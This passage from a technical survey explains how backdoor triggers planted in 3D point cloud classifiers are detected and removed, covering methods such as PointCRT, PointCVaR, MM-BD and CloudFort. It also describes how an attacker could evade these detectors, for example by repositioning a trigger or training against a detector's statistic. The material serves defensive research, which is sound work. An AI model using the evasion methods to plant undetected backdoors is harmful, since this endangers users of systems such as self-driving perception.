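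They expect intrinsic backdoors to differ from planted ones in two ways. First, the location of an intrinsic backdoor is usually also close to the objects of the target class, presumably because the added point imitates a part that those objects have, while an attacker's ball can be anywhere near the source objects. Second, an intrinsic backdoor tends to work from several places, so the separate searches in step 4 end at different locations for different clouds. With a planted backdoor, the searches should mostly end near the ball.

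The detector turns this into three measurements for each source class:

- r_s is the average distance from the location found in step 2 to the clean clouds of the source class.
- r_t is the average distance from the same location to the clean clouds of the suspected target class.
- w measures how well the separate searches agree with the group search. For each cloud, the detector takes the directions of the two locations from the origin and computes the cosine of the angle between them. It averages the cosines for each class, then rescales the averages so that the lowest class has w = 0 and the highest has w = 1.

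It combines them as

r = w · r_t / r_s

which is large only when the location is close to the source objects, not close to the target objects, and much the same for every cloud. The values below are invented to show how this works.

| Source class | r_s | r_t | w | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a planted backdoor | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| With an intrinsic backdoor | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
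| With neither | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The planted and intrinsic backdoors are equally close to the source objects, but the planted one has an r six times as large.

### How large r has to be

The defender has no clean classifiers from which to set a threshold for r, so the detector compares the classes within one model. It fits a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive values with a tail on the right, to the r values of the classes that seem normal. It then computes

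p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K − J)

where r_max is the largest r, G(r_max) is the probability that one value drawn from the fitted curve is below r_max, K is the number of classes, and J is the number left out of the fit. Raising G to the power K − J gives the probability that all the remaining classes would be below r_max. So p is the probability that at least one of them would reach r_max by chance. If p is below 0.05, the detector reports a backdoor and names the suspected target class.

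The fit leaves out the class with the largest r and every other class with the same suspected target. A model that has learned to label chairs with a ball as toilets may do the same with other objects, and including their large r values would stretch the curve and hide the backdoor. In one of the attacked classifiers, for example, two source classes had unusually large r values, and the suspected target for both was the attacker's target.

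To continue the example, suppose that two of 40 classes share the suspected target, so J is 2, and that the values for the other 38 follow an exponential distribution, a special case of the Gamma, with a mean of 0.5. The probability that one value reaches 3.6 is e^(−3.6/0.5), or 0.00075. The probability that at least one of the 38 does is 1 − (1 − 0.00075)^38, or 0.028, so the detector reports a backdoor. An r of 2 would give a p of about 0.5, because a value four times the mean is not unusual among 38 classes.

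### Eight of nine attacks

Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on their seven ModelNet40 attacks against PointNet, and on the chair-to-toilet attack against PointNet++ and DGCNN. All nine attacks used the random sphere with matched density and 15 poisoned samples. For each attacked classifier, they trained a clean one with the same settings. The detector used ten clean, correctly classified clouds per class, none from the training set.

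The method detected eight of the nine attacks and identified the correct target class for all eight. It narrowly missed the sofa-to-monitor attack, with p = 0.054. The clean classifiers had p values between 0.093 and 0.99, so none was falsely flagged. A cut-off of 0.06 would have separated all 18 classifiers correctly, but nobody could have known this before seeing the results.

For four of the attacked classifiers, p was too small for the software to distinguish from zero. These values depend on the tail of a curve fitted to fewer than 40 numbers, so they show that one class stood out clearly, but not that the chance of a mistake was that small.

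Xiang and colleagues also ran the test with parts of r left out. The table counts the classifiers with p below 0.05.

| Statistic | Attacked classifiers flagged (of 9) | Clean classifiers flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / r_s | 7 | 4 |
| r_t / r_s | 6 | 2 |
| w / r_s | 8 | 4 |
| w · r_t / r_s | 8 | 0 |

Distance to the source objects is thus enough to find most of the attacks, and the other two measurements mainly prevent false alarms. However, r_t made the detector miss the sofa-to-monitor attack, which it would otherwise have caught at p = 0.014. The ball in that attack may have been fairly close to where monitors have points, which would make the backdoor look intrinsic.

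Seven of the nine clean models were PointNets with the same training settings, yet their p values for r_t / r_s ranged from 0.000009 to 0.60. Either the intrinsic backdoors differ between training runs or the result depends heavily on which ten clouds the defender has. In both cases, nine clean models are too few to establish a false alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged 28% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the nine.

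### Attacks that the search could miss

The detector's designers also designed every attack in the test, and none was meant to evade it. An attacker who knew about r could lower it by placing the ball closer to where the target class has points. Moving the ball away from the source objects would also lower r. This might not reduce the attack's success rate as long as the ball stayed inside the bounding box, since Xiang and colleagues generally found higher success rates at greater distances.

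The p-value test also assumes that most classes are normal. This suits an attack with one source class, but the ball attack in *PointBA* works on objects of every class. Nearly all classes would then have the same suspected target, and the detector would exclude them all from the fit, leaving almost no classes from which to estimate normal behaviour. *STONE* also leaves no obvious set of unaffected source classes, because it gives every class several planted locations that lead to different targets.

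A classifier with few classes causes the same problem. In the two-class version of KITTI, the rescaling would normally give one class w = 0 and the other w = 1, however well their searches agreed. Excluding the larger r would then leave only one value for the fit. The detector would need a different test for that model, and Xiang and colleagues report results only for ModelNet40.

Triggers that add no points are a more basic obstacle. An added point does not reproduce a rotation, a bend or a change in intensity, so there is no reason to expect the search to end anywhere unusual. A textbook chapter from the same research group, *Backdoors for 3D Point Cloud (PC) Classifiers*, presents a detector also meant for other point cloud backdoors, but the 2021 experiments cover only inserted spheres.

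Experiments with images show how much a mismatch between the assumed and actual trigger can matter. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier detector that searches for faint patterns added to the whole image. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the detector found 93% to 100% of attacks that used added patterns, but only 13% to 23% of those that replaced a patch of pixels. It also wrongly flagged 23% of clean models, so a positive result would have been little evidence of a patch attack.

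A defender could write a separate search for each kind of trigger, such as a search for the smallest rotation that changes 90% of the labels. That might work for a fixed rotation, but not for the trigger Bian and colleagues designed, which changes each object differently, so there is no single set of point movements to recover.

Detecting a backdoor does not remove it, so the buyer can either reject the model or try to stop the attack using what the search found. Deleting points near the recovered location might work, but Xiang and colleagues do not report how close that location was to the real one, only whether the target class was right. The buyer could also add the recovered trigger to correctly labelled samples and train the model further. When Wang and colleagues tried this on images, attack success rates still ranged from 13% to 93%. They had 500 clean images per class, whereas Xiang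 and colleagues' defender has ten clouds per class.

### Detectors that assume no particular trigger

Wang and colleagues' own detector, MM-BD, avoids guessing the type of trigger. For each class t, it searches for the input that gives the class its largest possible lead over the others:

M(t) = max over x of [g_t(x) − max over k ≠ t of g_k(x)]

Here g is the model's score before conversion to probabilities. The search starts from random inputs and needs no clean samples. A trigger has to outweigh all the genuine features of an object, and training achieves this by making the model respond very strongly to the trigger. The target class of a backdoor should therefore have an unusually large M, whatever the trigger looks like. MM-BD compares M across the classes of one model, using a statistical test like the one for r.

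On CIFAR-10, the detector found 77% to 100% of the attacks in each of ten groups, which covered several kinds of trigger. Wang and colleagues also trained ten clean DGCNNs and ten that they attacked with inserted points. The detector correctly classified seven of the attacked models and eight of the clean ones, although the attacks themselves succeeded 99% of the time. On a speech task, it classified all 20 models correctly.

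They suggest that intrinsic backdoors explain MM-BD's weaker result on point clouds. Uneven class sizes may also have contributed, since a severely unbalanced training set caused false alarms on clean image models in another of their experiments. The results do not show whether MM-BD is better or worse than the 2021 detector, which Xiang and colleagues tested on only one attacked DGCNN. They also do not show how MM-BD handles other point cloud triggers. In an image test where the trigger was a smooth warping of the picture, MM-BD found all ten backdoors. IRBA bends point clouds in a similar way, so MM-BD would be worth testing against it.

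Wang and colleagues also repair the classifier by capping each neuron's output. The cap is low enough to weaken the extreme response to a trigger but high enough to preserve accuracy on clean samples. With 20 images per class, the cap lowered the attack success rate to 12% or less in eight of the ten CIFAR-10 groups. It had almost no effect on the other two, which used a faint chessboard pattern that barely raised the neurons' outputs. They report the repair only for images.

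An attacker who controls training can evade MM-BD. Wang and colleagues trained a backdoored image classifier with a penalty for a large M in the target class and a reward for large values in the others. The backdoor still worked 96% of the time, but MM-BD did not detect it (p = 0.34). One pass through the data took 642 minutes with this method, compared with 35 minutes for an entire normal training run. A dishonest supplier of trained models, the kind of attacker that SPBA assumes, might accept the longer training time.

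*Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a newer method that reconstructs the backdoor in the model's internal features instead of its input. It needs no training data and works for various kinds of trigger. The method might also work on PointNet and its successors, since they too turn each cloud into a list of features, but it would still have to distinguish planted backdoors from intrinsic ones.

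Papers on newer point cloud attacks contain little about detectors that inspect the model. *STONE*'s review of point cloud defences covers only outlier removal, and Ning and colleagues list preprocessing and ways of checking individual samples. Their tests are limited to the same kinds of defence, so neither paper measures how well its trigger would survive an inspection of the trained classifier.

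## Screening and repairing inputs

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and check the point clouds that go into it. Some defences only flag a suspicious cloud so that someone can reject it, while others modify the cloud to try to restore the correct classification. Most run while the model is in use, but a few search the training set. Outlier removal is the simplest example, but triggers such as density-matched balls and smooth deformations can survive it.

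### PointCRT: how much damage a label survives

Adding enough noise to a point cloud, deleting enough of its points or bending it far enough will usually change the label the classifier gives it. *PointCRT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes triggered clouds from clean ones by how much corruption it takes to change the label.

Some of the same researchers had already tried the idea on images in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Their method checks whether an image keeps its label about equally well under different kinds of damage, as clean images tend to. According to *PointCRT*, image detectors that make no assumption about the trigger don't work well on point clouds. One likely reason is that some kinds of damage change the labels of clean clouds far more often than others. For example, classifiers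 tolerate randomly deleted points much better than occlusion.

PointCRT bases its corruptions on ModelNet40-C, a set of ModelNet40 clouds artificially corrupted in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions change the density of the points, for example by hiding one side of the object or cutting out pieces. Others add noise, such as jitter or stray background points, and the rest rotate, shear or bend the object.

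For each kind of corruption j, the detector looks for the lowest level ℓ that changes the label:

s_j(X) = min { ℓ : f(C_j,ℓ(X)) ≠ f(X) }

Here C_j,ℓ(X) is the cloud after corruption j at level ℓ. The list of these levels is the cloud's corruption robustness score. The invented values below show what the scores might look like for three chairs.

| Input | Jitter | Rotation | Missing pieces | Background points |
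|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean chair | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Chair with a ball trigger | never | 4 | never | 5 |
| Chair with a 10° rotation trigger | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A point cloud containing the ball trigger keeps the target label under nearly every change to the input. The rotation trigger is fragile only to further rotation, so it gives a detector less evidence.

A second, much smaller classifier then uses the score to predict whether the cloud carries a trigger. The published code uses XGBoost, a library that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree could test whether the label stays the same under heavy jitter, and then whether a slight rotation changes it.

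#### What the defender needs

PointCRT needs only the labels that the suspect model returns, not its probabilities or internal features. Checking one cloud with all 15 corruptions at five levels each could take 75 extra predictions.

PointCRT also requires clean reference samples, as Parsons and Li point out, and a classifier trained to separate two groups normally needs examples of both. A defender who has never seen the attacker's trigger could get triggered examples by attacking their own model. Hu and colleagues provide code that poisons a dataset with an inserted ball, trains a model on it and runs the detector on the result. They also found that the scores of clean clouds change little from one backdoored model to another, which should help the detector work on a new model. The scores of triggered clouds may vary more, because they depend on the trigger.

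#### Detection scores by attack

Two common measures of a detector are AUC and the F1 score. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered cloud as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The F1 score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of triggered clouds that the detector catches. *PointCRT* reports an average AUC above 93.4% and an F1 score above 86.4%.

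Feng and colleagues later tested PointCRT against their own attack (SPBA) and four others. The table gives their scores in per cent, and Wizwand's *Backdoor Attack Detection on 3D Point Cloud* also lists them.

| Trigger | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted ball (*PointBA*) | 95.9 | 97.5 |
| Local deformation (IRBA) | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Spectral trigger on the full cloud | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| SPBA, 16 patches | 87.8 | 87.9 |
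| Rotation by 10° | 72.9 | 77.8 |

PointCRT detects IRBA nearly as well as it detects the ball trigger, although outlier removal hardly affects IRBA. The 10° rotation is the hardest trigger for it to detect, probably because a slightly turned chair otherwise looks normal. But random rotation during training can stop that trigger, so it complements PointCRT.

These scores would still mean many false alarms in practice. Suppose a test has equal numbers of clean and triggered clouds, the detector catches 88% of the triggered ones, and 88% of its warnings are correct. It therefore flags 12% of the clean clouds. If only one cloud in 1,000 carries a trigger in everyday use, the detector will give about 120 false alarms per 1,000 clouds and at most one correct warning.

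Ning and colleagues describe PointCRT but report results only for other detectors, so their intensity trigger, SRBA, would be an interesting test of it. The trigger survives damage to the coordinates very well, so the target label might last long enough to look abnormal. The same could be true of the attack in *Affinity Backdoor Attacks in Point Clouds* (Gao, Xia and Pan, 2025), which is designed to withstand corruption. PointCRT can flag a trigger that lasts too long just as it can flag one that fails too soon, so to avoid detection an attacker would have to make triggered clouds about as fragile as clean ones.

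PointCRT returns only a warning, so the user still doesn't know what the object is. It also requires a single label, so Parsons and Li think it would be hard to adapt to driving detectors.

### STRIP and spectral signatures

STRIP, a 2019 image defence, mixes an input with clean samples and measures the model's uncertainty about each mixture as entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the model's probability for class k. A mixture of a clean chair and a sofa might split the probability evenly between two classes, which gives an entropy of 1. If the chair carries a trigger and the model assigns a 99% probability to "toilet" for every mixture, the entropy is only about 0.08, and STRIP flags the input. The defender needs some clean clouds and the model's probabilities. STRIP missed SRBA's intensity trigger, but Ning and colleagues found that it separates clouds with *PointBA*'s ball from clean ones.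 This is probably because a ball can still set some of PointNet's maxima when another object's points surround it.

A defender can instead use spectral signatures to look for poisoned samples in the training set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and collects its internal features φ(x) for all the samples with one label. If the attacker has added a ball to some chairs and labelled them as toilets, their features may form a group separate from those of the real toilets. The defender finds the direction v in which the features vary most and gives each sample the score ((φ(x) − μ) · v)², where μ is the average feature. The defender then removes the samples with the highest scores and trains again. Ning and colleagues tested this method on 3,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples from each dataset, and it also failed to detect SRBA.

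*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) reports a similar failure for a newer trigger. The attack, UAtt3D, rearranges an object's points to spread them evenly over its surface. Its success rate was 87.2% after the defender filtered the training set with spectral signatures. In a separate test on DGCNN without any defence, the rate was 92.1%. The attack also resisted STRIP.

A training-set filter has to find nearly all the poisoned samples to be of much use. FLARE found at most 62% of the poisoned samples in any of the five attacks that Feng and colleagues tried. They had poisoned 10% of the training set, so the filter would miss poisoned samples equal to at least 3.8% of the original set. Xiang and colleagues' ball trigger needs far fewer, since eight poisoned samples gave it a success rate above 80%.

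Checking the samples by eye may favour the attacker. In the human study in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, people saw four clouds at a time and picked the one with the best quality. They picked the cloud altered by UAtt3D in 1,419 of 1,760 cases, or 81%, and an unaltered cloud in 170 of 880, or 19%. Evenly spaced points look better, so a reviewer who discarded the worst-looking clouds would keep the poisoned ones.

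### PointCVaR: deleting the most influential points

A warning about a suspicious input is of limited use to a robot that has to act on what it sees. *PointCVaR* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover the correct label by deleting the points that have the most influence on the prediction. Xinke Li, who helped design this defence, had earlier led the work on *PointBA*.

They call this influence the point's risk. For each point, they measure how much a small change in its features would change a score S:

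rᵢ = average over layers l of ‖∂S/∂xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾‖ / ‖∂S/∂F⁽ˡ⁾‖

Here xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the features of point i at layer l, where layer zero is the coordinates, and F⁽ˡ⁾ is the features of all the points. Dividing by the total puts the layers on the same scale. S is the model's classification loss plus a term for how unevenly the points are spaced.

Most points in a clean cloud have a low risk and a few have a high one. Added noise or a trigger makes this high-risk tail heavier. The method measures the tail with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a quantity from finance that averages the worst outcomes beyond a chosen level. At the 99% level, the CVaR of a cloud of 1,024 points is the average risk of roughly the ten riskiest. The method aims to delete the points whose removal reduces this average most, while keeping a fixed share of the cloud. In practice, it sorts the points by risk and deletes the riskiest.

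The single-step version deletes 8% of the points at once, or about 82 out of 1,024. The multi-step version deletes 5%, or about 51, over 20 rounds and recalculates the risks each time. The table shows the percentage of triggered test clouds that each model classified correctly when the two versions were tested against *PointBA*'s dirty-label ball on ModelNet40.

| Model | No defence | Statistical outlier removal | PointCVaR, single step | PointCVaR, 20 steps |
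|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 85.7 |
| DGCNN | 4.1 | 14.6 | 83.7 | 88.6 |
| PCT | 4.1 | 55.0 | 83.6 | 87.7 |
| GDANet | 4.1 | 37.3 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

The 4.1% in the first column is about 100 of the 2,468 test clouds, which is the size of one of the larger classes. The undefended models therefore probably gave every cloud the target label, which was correct only for objects of that class.

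On PointNet, the single-step version deletes more points than the multi-step version but has almost no effect. This is probably because a trigger point that sets none of PointNet's maxima has almost no influence, so its risk is close to zero. Once the most influential trigger points are gone, their neighbours in the ball set the maxima instead and the backdoor still works. Recalculating the risks reveals these neighbours. With five rounds instead of 20, accuracy on PointNet was only 35.8%.

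Against the clean-label attack, the multi-step version also raised PointNet's accuracy on triggered clouds from 39.2% to 78.3% on ModelNet40 and from 34.7% to 75.4% on ShapeNet. Both results fall short of the paper's claim of more than 80% accuracy against backdoor attacks across all models and datasets.

Deleting influential points lowers clean accuracy somewhat because it also removes some points needed to recognise the object. At these settings, PointNet scored about 85% on untriggered ModelNet40 clouds with the multi-step version and 88.5% with the single-step version, compared with around 90% normally.

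PointCVaR returns a repaired point cloud, which the same model then classifies. It needs no clean data or extra training, but it needs access to the model's internals to compute the gradients. A customer who can only send point clouds to a remote classifier could not use it.

The backdoor tests cover only a small ball at a fixed position. The multi-step setting could not completely remove a ball with more than about 51 points, and a rotation or deformation leaves no separate trigger points to delete. SPBA would probably be difficult too, because when Feng and colleagues marked the 40 most influential points in a cloud, *PointBA*'s ball was clearly visible among them, but for SPBA the points were spread much as they are in a clean model.

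### Repair by reconstruction

A defender can also rebuild the whole object rather than only delete points. The first methods to do this dealt with evasion attacks. DUP-Net removes outliers and then uses a network to fill in the surface with new points, and IF-Defense fits a smooth surface to the cloud and restores the points from it. *PWAVEP* (2026) lists two later methods, PointDP and Ada3Diff, which use diffusion models trained to turn noisy clouds back into plausible shapes. *PWAVEP*'s own method uses spectral wavelets to split the cloud into coarse and fine patterns, then uses those patterns to remove the attacker's changes.

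Such methods depend a good deal on how well they delete points. When Li, Lu and colleagues replaced DUP-Net's outlier filter with PointCVaR, PointNet's accuracy under one evasion attack rose from 40.1% to 81.7%. They did not report results for this combination against backdoors.

Success against evasion attacks is weak evidence of success against backdoors. An evasion attack usually depends on a precise arrangement of points, so a rough reconstruction can break it. A backdoored model has learned its trigger from many examples and often still responds to an altered version. Some triggers also leave the object looking plausible. A chair turned by 10° or bent slightly by IRBA is still a plausible chair, so a reconstruction network is unlikely to undo the change. The repair would change only the points' coordinates, so an intensity trigger might also survive, depending on how the defender assigns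 intensities to the new points.

Resampling the surface can also fail. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* tested four ways of resampling the clouds that UAtt3D had altered. Adding points midway between existing ones lowered the attack's success rate on PointNet++ to 66.2%. In the other seven combinations of method and model, the rate stayed between 93.5% and 98.8%, although resampling disturbs the even spacing that serves as the trigger.

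Reconstruction could even insert a trigger, since Bian and colleagues use reconstruction errors as their trigger. If a defender repaired every input with a network like the attacker's, clean clouds might pick up similar errors, and the classifier could give them the target label. Nobody seems to have tested this.

#### Using a second kind of data

A repair network given only the triggered cloud must infer which points belong to the object. Images or another kind of data could help. Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 defence by Lian, Du and colleagues that removes triggers by using a second kind of data to reconstruct the cloud, but did not test SPBA against it.

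The approach seems most promising for digital triggers. If an attacker edits only the LiDAR points, a camera image of the same chair still shows its true shape. A real ball used as a trigger would appear in both the cloud and the image, so the restoration might keep it as part of the scene. The defender also needs a matching image for every cloud and has to trust the camera, which BadFusion showed an attacker can target. ModelNet40 contains no photographs, so a test on it would have to use rendered images, which are much cleaner than a car's camera view.

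Parsons and Li note that existing repair methods were designed for single objects with a few thousand points, while a driving scan has around 100,000. Little is known about how well these methods work when used to repair a scan before it reaches a detector.

### When the repair network has a backdoor

A defender who repairs inputs with a purchased network has to trust that network as well. Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in autoencoders, networks that compress a cloud into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. The compressed list is called the latent code. Their attacker controls the training, like a dishonest supplier, and trains the network on two kinds of pairs:

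(X, X) for clean clouds, and (T(X), Y) for poisoned ones

T adds the trigger, and Y is a shape chosen by the attacker, such as a monitor. The network learns to reproduce ordinary objects, but to produce a monitor when given a chair with the trigger.

Planting a backdoor in a network that reconstructs its input is harder than planting one in a classifier, because a triggered chair still has most of the chair's geometry and the network tends to rebuild the chair. Yang and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the latent codes of poisoned samples towards a single bell-shaped distribution. The codes then carry less information about the original object and more about the target.

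They poisoned 10% of the training data and tested a ball, IRBA's deformation and the reconstruction-error trigger of Bian and colleagues. They measured success by Chamfer distance, which is based on how far each point in one cloud is from the nearest point in the other. The table gives their ModelNet40 results for the FoldingNet autoencoder, in thousandths.

| Trigger | Triggered output to target shape, basic attack | Triggered output to target shape, with penalty | Clean output to original, with penalty |
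|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1.1 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Local deformation (IRBA) | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Reconstruction errors (iBA) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

With the ball, the network reproduces the attacker's shape more accurately than clean objects, as might be expected when it has only one target shape to learn. IRBA is less reliable. On ShapeNetPart, its distance to the target was 22.1 without the penalty and still 13.8 with it. The comparisons don't include an autoencoder trained only on clean data, so they don't show how much the backdoor harms ordinary reconstruction.

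An autoencoder that repairs inputs for a classifier could itself be backdoored, though Yang and colleagues did not use theirs this way and leave the effects on other models to future work. Suppose a company puts a backdoored repair network in front of a clean classifier. Given a chair with the trigger, the network would output a convincing monitor, which the classifier would correctly label as a monitor. Inspecting the classifier would reveal nothing, and neither would screening the repaired cloud, because it no longer contains the trigger.

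The defender could avoid this by training the repair network on trusted data. An easier precaution would be to compare each cloud with its repaired version. Repair should change an object only slightly, so a chair that turns into a monitor ought to be easy to detect. An attacker could respond by choosing a target shape close to the original object, but that would limit which wrong labels the attack could produce.

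## CloudFort: removing one region at a time

A defender without a trustworthy repair network can delete part of a point cloud and see whether the predicted label changes. If the trigger is a small ball, deleting the region that contains it leaves an ordinary object with a piece missing, which the classifier may still recognise. CloudFort, by Lan and colleagues, deletes many regions in turn and infers the correct label from the pattern of predictions.

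Similar defences already existed for images. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) dealt with adversarial patches, small stickers designed to fool an already trained model. The researchers slid a blank 7 × 7 square across 28 × 28 pixel images one pixel at a time and classified the image at all 484 positions. Several of these positions completely hide a 5 × 5 patch, wherever it lies. The predictions at those positions should agree on the correct label, while the patch still fools the model at most of the others.

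### A defender with only the classifier

Lan and colleagues assume the defender has only the suspect classifier, without training data, clean point clouds or any means of retraining. Most of the defences in the previous two sections need at least one of these, or access to the model's internals.

CloudFort needs only the labels that the classifier returns, so a customer could use it on a remote classifier. Image researchers still study this situation. For example, *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes TRIM, a defence that finds and removes image triggers using only queries to the model.

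CloudFort divides a point cloud of a single object that has already been cropped from its surroundings. Deleting an eighth of a road scene would remove whole cars and pedestrians along with any trigger. A self-driving car would therefore have to detect and crop each object before using CloudFort, and a backdoored detector might miss a pedestrian at that stage.

### Making 32 sub-clouds

The usual preparation steps place the object's centre at the origin. CloudFort then works as follows:

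1. Cut space with the planes x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0. This gives eight octants, and two points lie in the same octant if their coordinates have the same signs.
2. Make eight sub-clouds, each of which contains every point except those in one octant.
3. Turn the original three planes by 45° about the x-axis and make eight more sub-clouds in the same way. Do this again with the original planes turned about the y-axis, and again about the z-axis.
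4. Classify all 32 sub-clouds with the suspect model and record the labels.

A partition is a way of cutting space. Suppose a pedestrian carries a ball of radius 0.04 centred at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The table lists the planes of each partition and their distances from the ball's centre.

| Partition | Planes | Distances from the ball's centre |
|---|---|---|
| Original | x = 0, y = 0, z = 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
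| Turned about x | x = 0, y = z, y = −z | 0.60, 0.14, 0.28 |
| Turned about y | y = 0, x = z, x = −z | 0.30, 0.35, 0.49 |
| Turned about z | z = 0, x = y, x = −y | 0.10, 0.21, 0.64 |

All the distances are greater than 0.04, so no plane cuts the ball. In every partition, the whole ball lies in one octant, and exactly one of the eight sub-clouds does not contain it.

CloudFort rotates only the planes that divide the cloud, not the points. It might be easier to rotate the cloud and reuse the code for the original planes, but a programmer would then have to rotate the points back before classifying them, because point cloud classifiers can be very sensitive to orientation. In *RobustPointSet*, Asgari Taghanaki, Luo and colleagues (2020) trained a PointNet without augmentation, and its accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 89.1% to 8.8% when they rotated the test objects about arbitrary axes.

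Each sub-cloud keeps about 896 of the 1,024 points if they are spread evenly. Lan and colleagues do not specify whether to centre, rescale or resample the remaining points. Leaving them where they are is simplest, and it keeps a surviving trigger where the model learned it. This matters because CloudFort's decision rule relies on the trigger still working in most sub-clouds.

### Are seven octants enough?

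CloudFort works only if the classifier still recognises an object with an octant missing. Lan and colleagues argue that it should, because a deleted octant resembles partial occlusion and the rest of the object usually keeps its essential features.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had tested almost the same operation. They split each ModelNet40 object into eight chunks along the axes and deleted one at random. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.5% for PointNet and from 92.5% to 85.4% for DGCNN. One version of PointNet++ dropped from 91.3% to 53.7%.

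A method that deletes every octant in turn has a problem that isn't obvious from these averages. PointNet's drop means that at least 8.5% of its correct predictions became wrong, or an average of about 0.7 of the eight sub-clouds for each object it normally recognises. Many objects probably keep the right label whichever octant is missing, while others lose it when any one of several octants is removed. For PointNet++, the average would be 3.3 of eight, which is far too many for a clear pattern.

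PointNet++ did not collapse like this in CloudFort's own tests, possibly because those models had trained with random rotation and jitter. Training on damaged clouds can also help. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues added noisy, sparse, occluded and otherwise altered clouds to the training set, but none with only a chunk missing. PointNet++ then reached 77.2% on objects with a missing chunk. McCoyd and colleagues likewise trained their image classifier on partly hidden images. CloudFort's defender has to use the classifier as it is, so can't train it in these ways.

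### Why a majority vote fails

With this method of cutting, combining the 32 labels by choosing the most common one usually gives the attacker's label.

In the example of the pedestrian with the ball, the ball lies inside one octant of each partition, so deleting that octant removes it. Deleting any of the other seven leaves the ball intact, and the classifier will probably still output "car". The vote would then be seven to one for "car" in every partition and 28 to four overall. Adding more partitions of the same kind would not change the ratio.

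Classifying each octant separately would reverse the ratio, because only one of the eight parts would contain the ball. But each part would show only a small piece of a person. Defences that vote over small parts, which a later section covers, have to compensate for that loss of information. CloudFort keeps most of the object in every sub-cloud, but the correct label will be in the minority as a result.

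The defender must then decide when to trust the minority prediction. In the ideal case, all eight predictions in each partition agree if the cloud is clean, and they split seven to one if it contains a trigger. Lan and colleagues give two reasons why real predictions may not follow this pattern. Deleting an octant can remove a part that the classifier needs, or it can leave a shape that happens to resemble another class, which they call an inherent backdoor. Xiang and colleagues found similar intrinsic backdoors by adding a single point, whereas here the defender causes the change by removing points.

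### The decision rule

CloudFort summarises the 32 labels with two numbers:

γ = the number of partitions in which the eight predictions include at least two different labels

δ = the number of different labels among all 32 predictions

It uses them to decide whether the cloud contains a trigger, with the thresholds that Lan and colleagues set:

| γ | δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | any | no trigger |
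| 3 | 2 or 3 | trigger |
| 3 | 4 or more | no trigger |
| 4 | 2, 3 or 4 | trigger |
| 4 | 5 or more | no trigger |

A trigger should cause a disagreement in nearly every partition, so CloudFort requires at least three disagreements. The disagreement should also be the same each time, between the target class and the true class, so Lan and colleagues treat a wide variety of labels as a sign that the cuts have damaged an ordinary object.

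If the verdict is "no trigger", CloudFort classifies the whole, uncut cloud and returns that label. The 32 predictions have no further influence. If the verdict is "trigger", it counts how often each label y appears among the 32 predictions, writes this count as n(y), and returns

the label y for which |n(y) − 4| is smallest

The number four comes from the ideal case, in which the true class appears once in each of the four partitions. Lan and colleagues give no rule for ties, such as counts of 24, 5 and 3, where two labels are equally close to four. A sensible choice would be the label that appears in more of the partitions, since the true class of a triggered input should appear in all of them.

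Checking a cloud takes at most 33 predictions, fewer than half of the 75 that PointCRT can require.

### Three worked examples

The counts below are invented, apart from the ideal pattern for a triggered person, which follows from Lan and colleagues' description.

| Input | Original planes | Turned about x | Turned about y | Turned about z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a ball trigger | 7 car, 1 person | 7 car, 1 person | 7 car, 1 person | 7 car, 1 person | 28 car, 4 person |
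| Clean airplane | 8 airplane | 8 airplane | 8 airplane | 8 airplane | 32 airplane |
| Clean desk | 7 desk, 1 table | 6 desk, 2 table | 8 desk | 7 desk, 1 table | 28 desk, 4 table |

For the person, all four partitions contain two labels, so γ is 4. The only labels are "car" and "person", so δ is 2, and CloudFort declares a trigger. The count for "car" differs from four by 24 and the count for "person" is exactly four, so CloudFort correctly returns "person".

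The airplane is easy to recognise whichever octant is missing. No partition contains a disagreement, so γ is 0 and δ is 1. CloudFort detects no trigger and returns the label for the whole cloud, "airplane". The answer would stay the same even if the classifier mislabelled one sub-cloud in each of two partitions, because γ would be only 2.

The desk contains no trigger, but the classifier labels it a table when certain parts are missing. Three partitions contain a disagreement, so γ is 3, and δ is 2. CloudFort declares a trigger. The count for "desk" is 24 away from four and the count for "table" is exactly four, so CloudFort returns "table". The classifier would have labelled the whole desk correctly, so the defence introduced the error.

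The desk and the triggered person have the same totals, 28 and 4, so no rule based only on totals could separate them. The desk's predictions differ in that one partition is unanimous and another splits six to two. But CloudFort allows for such deviations, because a real trigger doesn't always produce a perfect split.

### A false alarm replaces the majority label

The desk example is typical of false alarms. Once CloudFort declares a trigger, there are at most four different labels among 32 predictions, so the most common label appears at least eight times. Any label with a lower count is closer to four, so CloudFort can return the most common label only if all the labels are exactly tied, for example at 16 each. When a clean object's most common label is correct, as it usually is, a false alarm almost guarantees a wrong answer.

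A clean object is also at greater risk of losing its correct label when the classifier repeatedly confuses it with one similar class than when the errors vary. Suppose the desk's three partitions with disagreements had produced "table", "bench" and "piano" instead of "table" each time. The number of different labels, δ, would rise to 4, so CloudFort would declare no trigger and the desk would keep its correct label.

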